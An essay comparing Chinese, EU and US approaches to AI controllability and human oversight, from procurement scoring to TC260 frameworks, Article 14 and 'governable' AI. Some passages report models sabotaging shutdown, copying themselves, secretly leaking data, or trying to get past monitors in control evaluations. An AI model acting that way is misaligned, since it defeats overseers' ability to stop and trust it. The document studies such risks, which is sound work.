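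The draft guide also puts a number on independence. Assessors count a program's components and calculate

code autonomy rate = (self-developed components + domestic open-source components) / all components

A rate of at least 95% earns five points, 85–94% four, 70–84% three, 50–69% two, and anything lower one. Assessors multiply this by two other scores out of five, for valid open-source licences and for few unpatched vulnerabilities. The maximum is 125, and a program needs 100 for the top grade. Three imaginary programs by Chinese companies show how this works:

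| Program | Autonomy rate | Autonomy × licences × security | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed origin, no known flaws | 72% | 3 × 5 × 5 | 75 | Medium |
| Mostly foreign code, no known flaws | 20% | 1 × 5 × 5 | 25 | Low |
| Entirely domestic, many serious flaws | 100% | 5 × 5 × 1 | 25 | Low |

The bottom two programs tie, although only one has a known security problem. No program with an autonomy rate below 85% can reach the top grade, even if it is flawless in every other way. The guide is only a draft from an industry group, and assessors can adjust some of the bands, but it shows how a test of supplier risk can become a test of origin.

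The vocabulary of import substitution overlaps with this. In October 2025 another association circulated CSPSTC's *Evaluation standard for the maturity level of self-reliance and controllable* (2025). "Self-reliance and controllable" is the standard's English translation of 信创 (*xinchuang*), the usual name for China's drive to replace foreign IT with domestic products.

### Chips, frameworks and models

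Xi used the stricter term in 2025 when he called for 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") AI hardware and software. Five government bodies had pursued a similar goal in 2020, when they planned standards for AI chips, system software and development frameworks, the toolkits engineers use to build models. Their plan, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021), listed "independent innovation" among its eight principles, alongside "open collaboration", and called for guidelines on securing the AI supply chain.

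Public purchasing puts the preference into practice for hardware. In a tender in Guangxi, a supplier submitted a 关于符合本国产品标准的声明函, a declaration that its products meet the standard for domestic goods, under a 2025 State Council notice. The products included Huawei switches for an AI computing network. The form has fields for the factory's address and the share of component costs incurred in China, but the supplier entered only a slash for the share. The form has no field for the factory's owner, so a foreign company that manufactures in China might also qualify, and a switch that counts as domestic can still depend on foreign technology.

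American chipmakers complain about the wider policy. Their trade association, SIA (2025), told the US government that China limits foreign companies' access "in favor of heavily subsidized domestic players". SIA represents companies that lose sales this way. However, The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative's 2026 report on trade barriers also describes continuing Chinese plans to replace foreign technology.

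Counting components can understate a program's dependence on a foreign framework. A Chinese program with 199 small domestic components and one foreign framework it cannot run without would have an autonomy rate of 99.5%, which earns full marks. However, an open-source framework may be less risky than its foreign origin suggests, because the licence normally lets users keep and modify the code they already have, even if the supplier stops publishing improvements.

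The same distinction matters for AI models. If a Chinese hospital uses a foreign model over the internet, all three rights in the 2018 standard are at risk, because the provider sees the patient data that doctors type in, can change the model without notice and can close the account. If the hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the provider loses most of that power, whatever its nationality. The hospital would still need more than a list of components to work out whether the model contains hidden behaviour.

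### Whom the rules protect

Read alone, the general part of GB/T 36630 mainly protects the organisation that buys technology. The user starts the evaluation, and the three rights apply against Chinese suppliers as much as foreign ones. A domestic company that locks in its customers should lose points, whereas under the draft formula for independence, lock-in would make no difference and the company's domestic code would raise its score. The series is also broad in scope, as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018) covers servers with x86, Power and ARM processors, whose architectures all originated abroad.

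The general part of the text ends its list of risks with other situations that may endanger "national security and the public interest". The introductions to the product parts cite the Cybersecurity Law and trial measures on security reviews. The 国家互联网信息办公室 (the CAC) later replaced those measures with new rules. For any purchase under review, suppliers had to promise not to take users' data illegally, manipulate their equipment or cut off supply without good reason. These promises closely match the three rights, but the rules' stated aim was national security. Operators of critical infrastructure also had to report purchases that might affect national security, so they could not just accept the risk themselves.

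The user's interests and the state's can conflict here. A bank that preferred an American database would have lost some of its freedom to choose under the 75% target, although the later standard lists that freedom as a right. The three rights also do not protect a user from its own government. *中國大陸網路安全審查制度研究* (陳銘聰, 2018), a Taiwanese study of the reviews, raises the possibility that Beijing could use them as a pretext for surveillance. Ma argues that treating the reviews as retaliation against foreign countries would reduce them to a policy tool without solving China's security problems.

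Support for domestic industry is also explicit. The introduction to the processor part lists the "healthy and rapid development" of the processor industry among its purposes, and the Chinese chip designers Loongson and Phytium helped to draft it. Their involvement gives competitors a reason to examine the scoring closely, but it doesn't prove that the scoring is unfair, because companies often help to write standards for their own products. The text best supports the view that the general standard protects users, while the purchasing targets and measures of independence favour the state and domestic suppliers.

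Western governments also seek independence from suppliers, usually under names such as supply-chain security or technological sovereignty. Russian officials use the term "technological sovereignty" too. In August 2018 a US law barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei or ZTE. In January 2020 EU member states agreed on a "toolbox" for 5G networks, which recommends restricting high-risk suppliers and advises against depending on any one company.

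Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) points out that Beijing has dismissed foreign concerns about Huawei as excuses while expressing similar concerns about foreign technology at home. Wang's *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (2025) describes an emerging "digital security dilemma" between China and the United States. In a security dilemma, each side's defensive measures look like threats to the other. Huawei's switches can count as a safe domestic choice in Guangxi and a forbidden purchase for a US federal agency, and officials in both places can justify the decision by citing what a foreign supplier might do.

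## Controllability as human control: Chinese AI frameworks

China's procurement standard on secure and controllable technology took effect in April 2019. Two months later, a state committee on AI governance published *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) ("Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI"), which used the same four characters, 安全可控, as the title of one of its eight principles. It applied the phrase to AI systems instead of the companies that sell them. In the English version from the CAS Institute of Automation (2019), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the principle's title is "Safety and Controllability".

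In later Chinese documents, controllability also came to include rights, and then emergency switches. Almost all of these documents are voluntary guidance, so they are much better evidence of what developers are asked to do than of what they actually do.

### A right to stop the machine

Under the 2019 principle, AI systems should 不断提升 ("continuously improve") their transparency, explainability, reliability and 可控性 ("controllability"). Developers must therefore keep improving these qualities, whatever level they have reached. The committee did not define controllability or say who should exercise control. It also asked for 管控能力, which the English version translates as "control capacities". 管控 (*guankong*) combines "manage" and "control", and is commonly used for the way authorities manage traffic or borders. The English word "control" therefore covers both a quality of the system and a power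 of its supervisors.

The same principle calls for AI that resists interference (抗干扰性). This helps against hackers, but an emergency stop is also interference. A designer has to know whose commands the system should accept, which the principle does not specify.

The committee was more specific in its *新一代人工智能伦理规范* ("Ethical Norms for the New Generation of AI") of September 2021. The passage headed 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness") gives humans the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time (随时退出), and to suspend an AI system's operation at any time (随时中止). Its stated aim is to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

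Suppose the hospital in Chengdu that bought the medicine robot also installs an AI receptionist, which decides which patients see a doctor first. A patient who distrusts it can use the right to refuse by asking for a nurse at the start, or the right to leave by stopping partway through. The right to suspend the system is harder to interpret. The committee is very unlikely to have meant that any patient could suspend the receptionist for everyone, so either a patient may suspend only her own session, or the right belongs to someone else, such as the hospital.

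The more detailed articles suggest that the hospital or another authority should have control. Suppliers must give users a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode, but no article requires them to give users a stop button. Suppliers must also be ready to help 相关主体 ("the relevant parties") intervene in emergencies 依法依规 ("in accordance with laws and regulations"). Those parties could include the hospital, the police or a regulator. Developers must again improve controllability, along with a longer list of qualities such as predictability.

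The norms also restrict the people who manage AI, including those who make policy and carry out inspections. These managers must respect the privacy, freedom and dignity of others and must not misuse their powers. The committee evidently recognized that the people who control AI can also do harm. But CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes in an introduction to its translation that the norms set no penalties for anyone.

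In October 2023 Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeats word for word the clause about keeping AI under human control. It omits the rights to refuse, leave and suspend that people could claim in 2021. Instead, it requires 研发主体 ("research and development entities") to ensure human control, make AI more explainable and predictable, and make their data more accurate.

The Initiative also contains the formula that later Chinese documents cite, "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). Xi asked countries to keep improving these four properties of AI together. The Initiative lists controllability separately from safety and reliability, so the term presumably means something different from both, but the text doesn't define it.

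Because Xi addressed the Initiative to other governments, it also deals with control by states. Under the Initiative, a company that offers AI abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and legal jurisdiction. Xi opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. By this reasoning, a government has a claim over a foreign chatbot within its borders even if its users and developer are content without government involvement.

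China doesn't insist on the word "controllable" in every international text. In November 2023, a month after Xi's proposal, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't use the word. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the declaration's aim of AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The 2024 UN resolution, which China co-sponsored, also omits the word.

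### Circuit breakers and one-click control

TC260 wrote its AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to put the Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from the European standards organisations' expert in China. But the goal in the English text that AGORA reproduces is "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" AI, with transparency in place of Xi's controllability.

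Version 1.0 does list loss of control as a risk, in two senses. In the first, misuse or an attack makes an AI system fail in a field such as energy, traffic or medicine. In the second, a future AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. TC260 put the second risk last in its list of ethical risks, after AI's effects on traditional views of employment and fertility.

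The closest remedy in that part of the text is emergency "management and control measures" for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health. The hospital's receptionist would probably need these measures. A laboratory training a more capable model might not, although a model that tries to copy itself could well appear there first. TC260 also proposed registering systems above a certain computing threshold and protecting them from the design stage. That would apply to the laboratory, but registering a model doesn't stop it.

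In Version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 describes the danger in much the same words, warning that AI could make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and end up "vying with humanity for control" (English as quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). But it expanded its response, adding a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an annex of principles for trustworthy AI, which include ultimate human control and value alignment.

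The annex puts human control first. It calls for a control system that keeps the final decision with people at "critical stages". Sheehan and Singer report that the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations".

A household circuit breaker cuts the current automatically when too much flows, whereas a person has to press a one-click control. The hospital could fit a breaker that halts its AI receptionist if the system classes more than 30% of a morning's patients as emergencies. It could also give the duty manager a button to press if, for example, a nurse found a child with meningitis at the back of the queue. The breaker works without anyone watching, but it reacts only to failures that its designers foresaw. The manager can also respond to failures nobody foresaw, as long as someone tells her about them. Either would count as a controller under TS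 8200.

Both measures leave the hospital without a receptionist. Version 2.0 also includes rolling a model back to an earlier version during research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A rollback keeps the service running but requires more preparation, because the developer must have kept the old version and must know that it doesn't have the same fault.

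A switch is also of little use if the AI can disable it. In a case study of the AI agent OpenClaw, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommended running kill switches on separate infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

TC260's framework recommends circuit breakers and one-click control for highly autonomous operations. A Chinese developer who left out the circuit breaker would break no rule, although TC260 could later put the measure into a mandatory standard. The *Singapore Consensus* also states that the framework "mandates" these measures, which is too strong, and likens this to the EU AI Act.

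TC260 has begun to add detail in other documents. A week after version 2.0, it issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports. It has also published a 90-page study of AI agents, which identifies 11 threats. Most are everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the remedies include "system intervention mechanisms" and limits on an agent's autonomy. A limit on autonomy works before anything goes wrong. For example, the hospital could let its receptionist rank patients but give it no access to the drug-ordering system.

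How strict the measures should be depends on the risk, which Version 2.0 grades on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on what the AI is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, Version 1.0 organised its advice by group, such as developers, service providers and users, while Version 2.0 organises it by stage in a system's life, from research to daily use. This helps engineers see when to act, but it may make it harder to work out who is supposed to do so when one company trains a model, another uses it to build an automated receptionist and a hospital runs it.

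Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for the danger that a model will obey a user who wants to do harm, such as a terrorist asking about weapons. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Stopping the model after it has answered would be too late, so TC260 recommends keeping such material out of the training data.

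Developers want a model to follow human instructions so that it doesn't escape human control, but they also want it to refuse some users' instructions so that it doesn't spread weapons knowledge. The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), doesn't resolve this tension, since, according to researchers at Tsinghua University, it has no established definition for AI in Chinese writing.

### The 2026 guideline and Framework 3.0

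In May 2026 TC260 published a guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which it drafted with Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and others. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, calls the guideline a "principle-based and reference technical document". One of its principles is controllability and trustworthiness, the same pair as in the 2021 norms. The guideline calls for human "leadership" over AI applications, with ways to intervene at key stages.

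The guideline also asks organisations to retain "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes, so that AI doesn't replace too much human decision-making. A stop button alone doesn't prevent this. If a doctor in Chengdu has accepted the AI receptionist's ranking for three years without checking it, she can still press the button but may no longer be able to tell when she should. The guideline advises ordinary users to avoid dependence on AI and not to let it replace their relationships with people. This advice treats users as needing protection from their own habits, whereas the emphasis in 2021 was on their right to leave.

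TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Its guiding principles include 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability", according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The phrase 安全可控 is again the one used in the 2018 procurement standard. Since version 3.0 covers the supply chain as well as data, models and applications, the phrase may refer here to both suppliers and machines.

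*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, says that better testing and tracing should make risks 看得见、管得住, roughly "visible and manageable". This resembles TS 8200's conditions on visibility and instructions, but the Chinese phrase is about risks rather than systems. A regulator could manage a risk by banning a product that nobody can stop once it is running, without making the product any more controllable.

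Version 3.0 assigns responsibilities more clearly than the earlier documents. Government departments improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring. Companies have the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. The responsible organisation should be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. Industry bodies regulate themselves, and the public has a supervisory role. In Chengdu, the hospital and its suppliers would handle daily control, while officials set the rules and check the results.

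### Tests and thresholds

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, told the broadcaster that under it companies will assess themselves, third parties will verify the results, and regulators will review them and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests would be useful, but none of them would measure whether a person can stop a system.

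CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has focused on company procedures. Its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) starts from Xi's four properties and proposes that companies organise their governance and identify, assess and respond to risks. A company could complete all these steps without measuring controllability. Thirteen months later, the institute's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) still described defences for AI as exploratory and found AI harder to test than conventional networks and data systems.

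In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The framework contains detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that the two organizations consider intolerable.

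These loss-of-control thresholds measure whether a model could escape if it tried, whereas a stop-button test shows whether people can halt the system. An evaluator might put the model in a sealed computer network and see whether it can copy itself to another machine. A weak model could pass this test without having a stop button, and a strong one could fail it despite having obeyed every command. The escape test is more informative for advanced models, because past obedience is poor evidence about a model that could avoid being stopped.

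Concordia AI also monitors models already in use. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the summaries in its *AI Safety in China*. Concordia is not a regulator, so crossing one of its thresholds doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

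The China AI Safety and Development Association may not be the body to give such thresholds official weight. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents it as China's version of the AI safety institutes in other countries. In July 2025, however, it acted as a convener rather than a tester, holding a session at which Chinese AI companies updated the safety commitments that 17 of them had signed the previous December. Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation, WAIO, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

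Chinese institutions also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that Beijing had opened AI safety for discussion but hadn't yet made up its mind. TC260's frameworks are consistent with this judgment, since they treat loss of control much more seriously than in 2024 but still aren't binding.

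### Which humans?

The Chinese text makes the controller harder to identify than the English does. The word for "human" in the clause on human control is 人类 (*renlei*), which usually means humankind. The 2021 norms use a different word, 用户 (*yonghu*), for the users to whom suppliers owe a simple exit. Humankind can't press a button, so some person or institution has to act on its behalf. The documents give different powers to four candidates:

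| Possible controller | Powers or duties in the Chinese documents |
|---|---|
| User | May refuse or leave an AI service (2021) |
| Developer or operator | Keeps AI under human control (2023); builds in emergency stops (2025); detects and deals with problems (2026) |
| Society | Supervises AI in general terms (2024 and 2026) |
| State | Has jurisdiction over foreign AI (2023); writes rules and checks companies' assessments (2026) |

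Users have the clearest individual right, but it only lets them stop using the system. The company has the most direct control, since it builds and runs the switches. Society has the vaguest role. Version 2.0 adds complaint channels, according to Geopolitechs, and a complaint may persuade someone else to act. The state has authority over the company but may not have a switch of its own.

Sheehan and Singer's view that "human control" includes the party's control is therefore reasonable, but it is based more on their understanding of Chinese politics than on the documents' wording. None of these documents reserves the power to stop an AI system for officials, though they do make officials the supervisors of whoever holds that power.

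The stated purposes are equally broad. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that version 2.0 protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, put more emphasis on runaway AI that could threaten human survival. An AI that escaped everyone's control would threaten security, stability and survival, so a party official and a foreign safety researcher could want the same circuit breaker. The slogan "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" is also used broadly. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI interpreted its use in an essay about the security risks of new technology in general as a sign of concern about losing control of AI.

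In other cases the purposes conflict. Suppose the AI receptionist in Chengdu starts telling patients that the hospital has seen far more cases of a new infection than the city has announced. The patients want it to continue because the information helps them protect themselves, but the health bureau wants it turned off to prevent panic. The manager's one-click control works equally well whether she uses it for the patients' sake or on the bureau's orders.

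TC260's call for humans to have the final decision doesn't settle whether she should press it. The 2021 norms come closer to an answer, because under them the supplier should help the relevant parties intervene "in accordance with laws and regulations". The answer would then depend on what Chinese law allows the bureau to order and whether the manager could safely refuse.

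## Human oversight and governability: the EU and US terms

The Chinese documents give the hospital manager in Chengdu a way to control the system but do not make clear whether she may refuse to use it. EU lawmakers wrote more about the person's role than about the means of control. Their term in the AI Act is "human oversight", which means that somebody understands a system, can overrule it and can stop it. The US Department of Defense prefers "governable", which describes what an organisation can do to a system that behaves in unintended ways.

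The two terms lead to different results in the case of a bank in Lyon that buys software to score 1,000 loan applications a week and recommend whether to lend. An employee, the overseer, has to confirm each recommendation. She confirms 990 of them after about eight seconds each and changes the other ten. She also has a working stop button.

### Five abilities for the overseer

*Article 14*, the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, hiring software and many medical devices. Such a system must reach its user in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, listed in clauses (a) to (e).

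Under clause (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the scoring software was trained mostly on the records of salaried employees, she should know that its scores for freelancers are less reliable, and she should be able to notice if it suddenly refuses twice as many of them. Under clause (b), she must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Under clause (c), she must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 620 might mean a probability of default or only a rank among applicants, and a lender who confuses the two will make bad loans.

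Under clause (d), she can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Under clause (e), she can intervene in its operation or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". The safe state for a loan system has to be chosen carefully, because if the bank's computers treat every unscored application as refused, pressing the button harms the applicants it should protect.

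Only these last two clauses closely resemble controllability in the international standard, TS 8200. The standard doesn't require anyone to understand what the system shows, and it allows the controller to be software. Article 14 reserves oversight for "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the bank in Lyon couldn't appoint a monitoring model like OpenAI's as overseer.

The Act also defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that arise when the bank uses the system as its maker intended. Software that works to specification but rejects nearly every applicant from a poor district is therefore a matter for the overseer, who protects the applicants' rights even though she works for the bank.

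For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the double check disproportionate. The exemption therefore covers state uses in which a false match can lead to someone being detained.

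### What the software maker owes and what the bank owes

The Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. In the Lyon case, the software company might supply the override function and recommend a limit on how many applications one person reviews a day.

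Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. This goes well beyond the ability to intervene. A trainee who can click "override" but needs her manager's permission to do so lacks authority, and a senior banker who has never learned what the score means lacks training, though both would qualify as controllers under TS 8200.

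If the bank has reason to think the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, but they can't stop the system or help choose who oversees it.

In one situation the Act gives an outside body the power to stop a system. Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can request it up to 48 hours late, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. This is the closest the Act comes to a check on a deployer when the overseer shares the deployer's aims.

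The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The duty to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias falls mainly on the provider, and the two scholars consider it hard to enforce. Much of the bias in Lyon probably comes from the bank's workload and targets, which the software company doesn't control. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen, but it is harder to check whether the overseer still notices it after 600 applications.

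### Standards still in draft, and later deadlines

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Without one, companies use their own approaches. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams often present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows reporting lines but not whether anyone reads the applications.

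Harmonised standards should provide tests for the adjectives used in the Act. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the others.

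The German standards body, DIN, published the draft human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) addresses several weaknesses of the EU AI Act. The draft has sections on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on testing for automation bias and raising awareness of it. It treats "disregard", "override" and "reverse" as separate functions. It also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, and has a section on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026.

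Comments on the human oversight draft may come too late to change the standard's first edition. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they apply this to the human oversight draft, a consumer group that found the reaction times too lax would have to wait for a revision. Who gets heard in the drafting is already disputed. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, pressed for more openness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14 to help companies until the standards are ready.

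The missing standards were one reason why lawmakers postponed the rules themselves. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date on which the amendment took effect, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
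| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, and most other parts of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone uses, such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Credit assessment is among the uses whose compliance deadline moved to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The bank in Lyon therefore has a year left before Articles 14 and 26 apply to its software.

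### Governable

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system performs its intended function, and people can detect and avoid unintended consequences. The department must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". For example, if software that plans fuel deliveries starts sending tankers to a closed base, the department should notice and be able to take the software out of use.

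The principle doesn't specify who deactivates the system. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed "human or automated" disengagement, but the department left out "human or automated". An automatic circuit breaker that halts the tankers would still fit the final text. On this point the principle is closer to TS 8200 than to the AI Act, although it adds a duty to notice that something is wrong.

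*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that "unintended" can refer to the intentions of either the developer or the deployer, and that these can conflict. A model following its developer's privacy rules might refuse to help an intelligence agency, or secretly report the agency's data to outsiders. The developer could regard this as the model working properly, while the agency would regard it as a security breach. China's procurement standard addresses a related worry, the customer's fear that a product is under its supplier's control.

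Pistillo and Stix doubt that an off switch is enough evidence of governability. In controlled simulations, models have tried to sabotage their own shutdown mechanism or copy themselves elsewhere. The memorandum recommends two kinds of test. In a scheming evaluation, testers look for a model that secretly pursues its own goals. In a control evaluation, they attack the safeguards, for example by having a model try to get past its monitor. The department would decide in advance what results it expects and start with low-stakes uses before moving to riskier ones. These tests would detect a system that can stop but doesn't, a case the definitions in TS 8200 don't cover.

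American civilian guidance goes into more detail about responsibility. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, asks organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Superseding a system means replacing it, for example with a human loan officer. Someone must be responsible for doing this and know that they are. A separate provision on monitoring after release includes "appeal and override" as well as decommissioning. Appeal gives a role to people affected by the system, whom the defence principle omits. Organisations should also define, assess and document human oversight. But NIST acknowledged in the framework that experts did not agree on robust ways to measure trustworthiness.

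In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House used "control" in two unrelated senses. The first comes from research, where "AI control" means methods that keep a model from doing damage even if its goals differ from those of the people running it. The White House used this sense when it set a goal of advances in AI interpretability, control and robustness. The second sense is export control, which concerns who can buy American chips. The plan's references to "control" have more to do with China's access to hardware than with stopping an AI system.

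The older vocabulary survived the change of government in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI, but companies could still follow NIST's framework, which did not depend on the order. The Action Plan called for NIST to remove passages on topics such as misinformation and diversity, but not the provisions on override. It also directed the defence department to refine its responsible-AI frameworks. Pistillo and Stix, writing after the plan came out, still treat "governable" as part of those frameworks. However, the term is departmental policy, which private banks do not have to follow.

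### 990 approvals a week

The software in Lyon passes the American tests fairly easily. The bank can switch it off and go back to human loan officers. If the software began approving applicants with forged payslips, that would be unintended behaviour, and the bank would have a motive to detect it and the means to respond. But if it refused nearly everyone in one district because the bank wanted it to, for profit, the behaviour would be intended and a governable system could continue. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately protects American borrowers by banning discrimination and requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

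The district clearly falls within the overseer's responsibilities under Article 14, but it's less clear that her eight-second review breaks any rule. The provider can point out that its software *enables* her to understand, interpret and override, as the five clauses require. The bank can point to her training certificate and her authority. Neither article sets a minimum time or a minimum number of overrides. An inspector would have to argue that "necessary support" includes time, or that nobody can "effectively" oversee a loan decision in eight seconds. The second argument is stronger because effectiveness is the general requirement that the five clauses serve.

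The approval rate proves less than it seems to. Ten overrides a week can be exactly right or hopelessly few, depending on how often the software is wrong:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Most that ten overrides can correct | Wrong decisions that remain, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |

Even the top two rows assume that she picks the right ten. To test this, the bank could add some applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to her queue and count how many she catches. Catching 18 out of 20 would suggest that her speed comes from skill, while catching only one would mean that the decisions are in effect automated, even though she reviews them.

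The time also matters because it shows who made the choice. A bank that assigns one person to review 1,000 applications has decided in advance that she won't read the files. The task takes a little over two hours at eight seconds per application, but would take 83 hours, more than two working weeks, at five minutes each.

Until December 2027, the bank is governed mainly by older law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank that follows the score 99% of the time would struggle to argue that it does not draw strongly on it.

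### How people perform as overseers

Critics of human oversight argue that the Lyon case is typical, and that the overseer is there mainly to make an automated decision look like a human one. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, described in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system and others did not. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on a bank's employee to protect the bank's applicants.

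Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong. Explanations can make matters worse. When 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to significantly worse choices. This is a problem for clause (c), because a provider may well offer simple explanations to help people interpret the output.

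Experiments like these isolate the effect of a bad recommendation but provide little evidence about workplaces. Two public programmes provide some. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many passed them on without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In both countries, staff had the formal power to intervene, but their organisations made it unlikely that they would.

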